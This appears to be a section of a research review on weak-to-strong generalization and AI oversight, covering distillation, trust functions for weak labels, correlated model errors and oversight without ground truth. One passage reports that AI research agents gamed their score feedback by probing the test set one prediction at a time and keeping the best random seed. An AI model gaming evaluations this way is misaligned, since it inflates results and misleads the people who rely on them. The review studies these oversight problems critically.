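A large neural network can reproduce all of its supervisor's mistakes, but a regression of the form $y = bx$ cannot, however many examples it sees. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on other models' full probabilities, using up to 512 billion tokens of text. Some students larger than their teachers had a lower loss than the teachers on real text, but only when distillation data was limited. With more data, the students' loss rose again until it matched the teachers'.

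Busbridge and colleagues explain why a larger student eventually loses its advantage over its teacher. The student can represent the teacher's function, and with enough examples it learns that function in full, including the mistakes. They note that this doesn't explain why the student was better earlier. The students had no pretraining to draw on, and they couldn't have gained by averaging out sampling noise, because the teacher supplied exact probabilities. The early gain probably came from the students' bias toward simpler patterns, which are easier to learn than the teacher's peculiar mistakes.

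*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a mathematical model of a small image network. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by whether they require early stopping, stronger regularization or a student with more capacity. It examines the number of teacher-labelled examples as a separate factor, using a student and a teacher that can represent the same functions.

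More training data can make a flexible student less accurate, contrary to the usual advice. The student needs enough examples to learn the task, but with too many it also learns the supervisor's errors. Goldberg's models of clinicians improved with more profiles because they were weighted sums, which can't learn a clinician's lapses. Pretraining doesn't prevent the problem, since Burns and colleagues' pretrained students started to lose accuracy within a single pass through the data.

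### Choosing which weak labels to trust

Developers can remove bad labels before training instead of hoping that the student will overrule them. The obvious filter keeps the labels in which the supervisor is most confident. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) compared this filter with a trust function, a small network that estimates the probability that an answer is right from the supervisor's activations at the end of the answer. They trained the trust function on questions with known answers, then used it to select among the supervisor's answers to new questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for their largest students.

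| | General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1 | 52.6 | 28.5 | 6.9 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7 | 86.0 | 38.3 | 38.1 |
| Supervisor's most confident labels | 75.1 | 85.7 | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9 | 87.1 | 41.5 | 44.1 |
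| Correct labels | 81.2 | 87.0 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

On the knowledge questions, selecting labels by confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with selecting them at random, across all eight pairs of models. The trust function brought accuracy close to that achieved with correct labels. It made less difference on competition mathematics, where an eight-billion-parameter student with a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor scored 26.0% with randomly chosen labels, 26.6% with the trust function and 27.4% with correct labels.

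The first column also reveals a weakness of PGR. The student trained on random weak labels has a PGR of (74.7 − 43.1)/(81.2 − 43.1) ≈ 0.83, but the untrained student would score 0.81 by the same formula. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student, which gives 12%. If an experiment reports only PGR, readers can mistake abilities the student would have shown anyway for an effect of the weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that a prompt with five correct examples worked about as well as fine-tuning for their largest models on many language tasks, so some of the gains they report may not depend on the weak labels.

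In chess, the large Qwen student did better with filtered weak labels, scoring 44.1%, than with correct ones. Most of this advantage must have come from which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the few selected moves that the dataset counts as wrong with the official solutions, the score fell only to 43.6%. The filter preferred easier puzzles, but random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty brought the student only to 35.9%. Both students trained on the same number of puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels would beat a larger supply of correct ones.

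When each student supervised the next larger one, the final score rose to 48.2%. However, the trust function needs correct labels for similar questions. It worked poorly when the labeled questions had a different format, for example when it was trained on multiple-choice questions and then used to judge chess moves.

### Automated research on the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. The supervisor was a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was a four-billion-parameter one. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like the reward modelling where Burns and colleagues had their worst results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

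One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects each label using the student's own opinion. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, and it picks the better reply 70% of the time. The untrained student gives A only a 10% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.21$$

so the corrected label favours B. The method has to estimate the supervisor's reliability without correct labels, which it does from signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's opinion changes with the wording of the question.

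When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The student's initial predictions about which reply was better were too weak to correct the labels. In the example, a student that gave A a 50% chance would leave the supervisor's probability unchanged at 0.7. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the predictions poorly by asking the model only for a one-token choice between A and B.

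The figure of 0.97 also depends on feedback that real oversight would lack. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score, so they could use the test set to guide their search. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score, and others kept whichever random seed scored best. The best method did also work on new mathematics and coding datasets, with some retuning. A second method worked on new mathematics data but failed on code, where the student's initial predictions were worse.

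People could use this kind of search to find methods on tasks they can check and then apply them to tasks they can't, but the methods may not transfer. The trial on Sonnet 4 shows that a method can fail even when it is moved to another task of the same type. The researchers could measure that failure, which would be harder on tasks people can't check.

### Errors that supervisor and student share

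A student can correct a supervisor's label only if the student is right where the supervisor is wrong. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions and the student, without supervision, would be wrong on 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 6% of questions, and a method that always picked the correct answer when either one gave it would score 94%. If the supervisor is wrong on every question the student gets wrong, the same method would score at most 80%, the same as the student without supervision.

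Language models share many mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors have become more similar as their capabilities have grown, even after allowing for the agreement that higher accuracy brings. This reduces what one model can gain from training on another's labels. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at .77 on average, compared with typically .1 to .3 between human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors removes about 15% of the error variance at a correlation of .77, but 53% at .2. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an outcome nobody could foresee pushes everyone's error in the same direction.

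Human supervisors differ from models in more ways than a small model differs from a large one, so their mistakes might overlap less with the model's, but the available evidence is not very reassuring. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated, strongly on one set of forecasting questions and more modestly on a set of social-science experiments. Prompts that asked the model to take a different view rarely changed the correlation enough to help.

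### From easy cases to hard ones

People can still label easy cases correctly. Easy-to-hard generalization means training a model on those cases and relying on it to extend what it learned to harder ones. This avoids wrong labels, but the training cases differ from the ones the model will have to handle. It can still work. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on small planning problems got better at larger ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did best.

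*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that, across model families and sizes, training helped much less as the gap between training and test levels widened. For oversight, the relevant gap is between the hardest cases people can check and the harder cases they want the model to handle, where nobody can measure its performance.

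In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared methods that learn from easy labels with methods that use no labels and look for mutually consistent answers. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

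Training on easy labels did clearly work in one case. Canavan and colleagues trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick out malicious computer commands. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one 87% of the time. No method that learned from the unlabelled commands exceeded 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe, as they would be in practice. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached only 67%. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training, but they point out that it relies on confidence losses similar to those in some of the methods that failed.

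### Oversight when nobody can check the answers

Every result in this section depends on someone having the correct answers. Burns and colleagues used them to measure the ceiling and the student. They also consulted the answers many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of that process. The trust function learned from correct answers to similar questions, and Wen and colleagues' agents received scores based on correct answers.

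Without ground-truth labels, one can measure how often the student disagrees with its supervisor but can't tell which of them is right. Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and the student disagrees on 20% of them. The student's accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, if it is wrong every time they disagree, to 90%, if it is right every time. A filter built on the supervisor's judgment has the same problem, since it will tend to remove correct answers that the supervisor can't follow and keep mistakes that the supervisor shares.

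Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't, in general, establish whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. In their example, the input consists of three independent coin flips $u$, $z$ and $v$, each +1 or −1. The supervisor answers $2u + z + v$. The student can use only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u + z$. If the correct answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$, dropping $v$ raises the mean squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. If the correct answer is instead $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$, the supervisor's $v$ term has the wrong sign, and dropping it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The inputs and both models' answers are the same in the two cases, so no test that uses only these can distinguish them.

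A modest number of correct labels can be enough to tell whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. For squared error, Li and Cai show that this depends on one unknown quantity, the average product of the correct answer and the difference between supervisor and student. The number of labels needed to estimate it doesn't grow with the size of the student. But the labels have to come from the same kind of cases the student is being judged on. A sample of easy cases could show that the student beats its supervisor on those, but not whether it does on hard ones.

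*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) offers practical evidence for optimism. It describes an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that was trained without any human labels, using labels chosen to be logically consistent and, according to the model, predictable from one another. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained on production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. This suggests that the model already has much of what it would learn from human labels. People could still check the tasks on which the assistant was scored, so the result doesn't show that the method works beyond human ability. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody can check the tasks, a method may fail unnoticed until the damage is serious.

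Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too favourable, partly because their student models had learned from human text that contains correct answers to many of the test tasks or to similar ones. No such text exists for abilities that people lack, so those abilities may be harder to bring out. Their partial reply is that AlexNet, an old image classifier, successfully supervised stronger image models that had been pretrained without labels.

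Burns and colleagues' other concern is that a student may learn to predict what its supervisor would say. This was hard for their large models when the supervisor was a small model, whose mistakes they had rarely encountered. Models trained on human writing have seen a huge number of human mistakes, which may be much easier for them to reproduce. The researchers suggest testing this by having people who know less than the model, such as eight- or nine-year-old children, supervise it on questions that adults can check.
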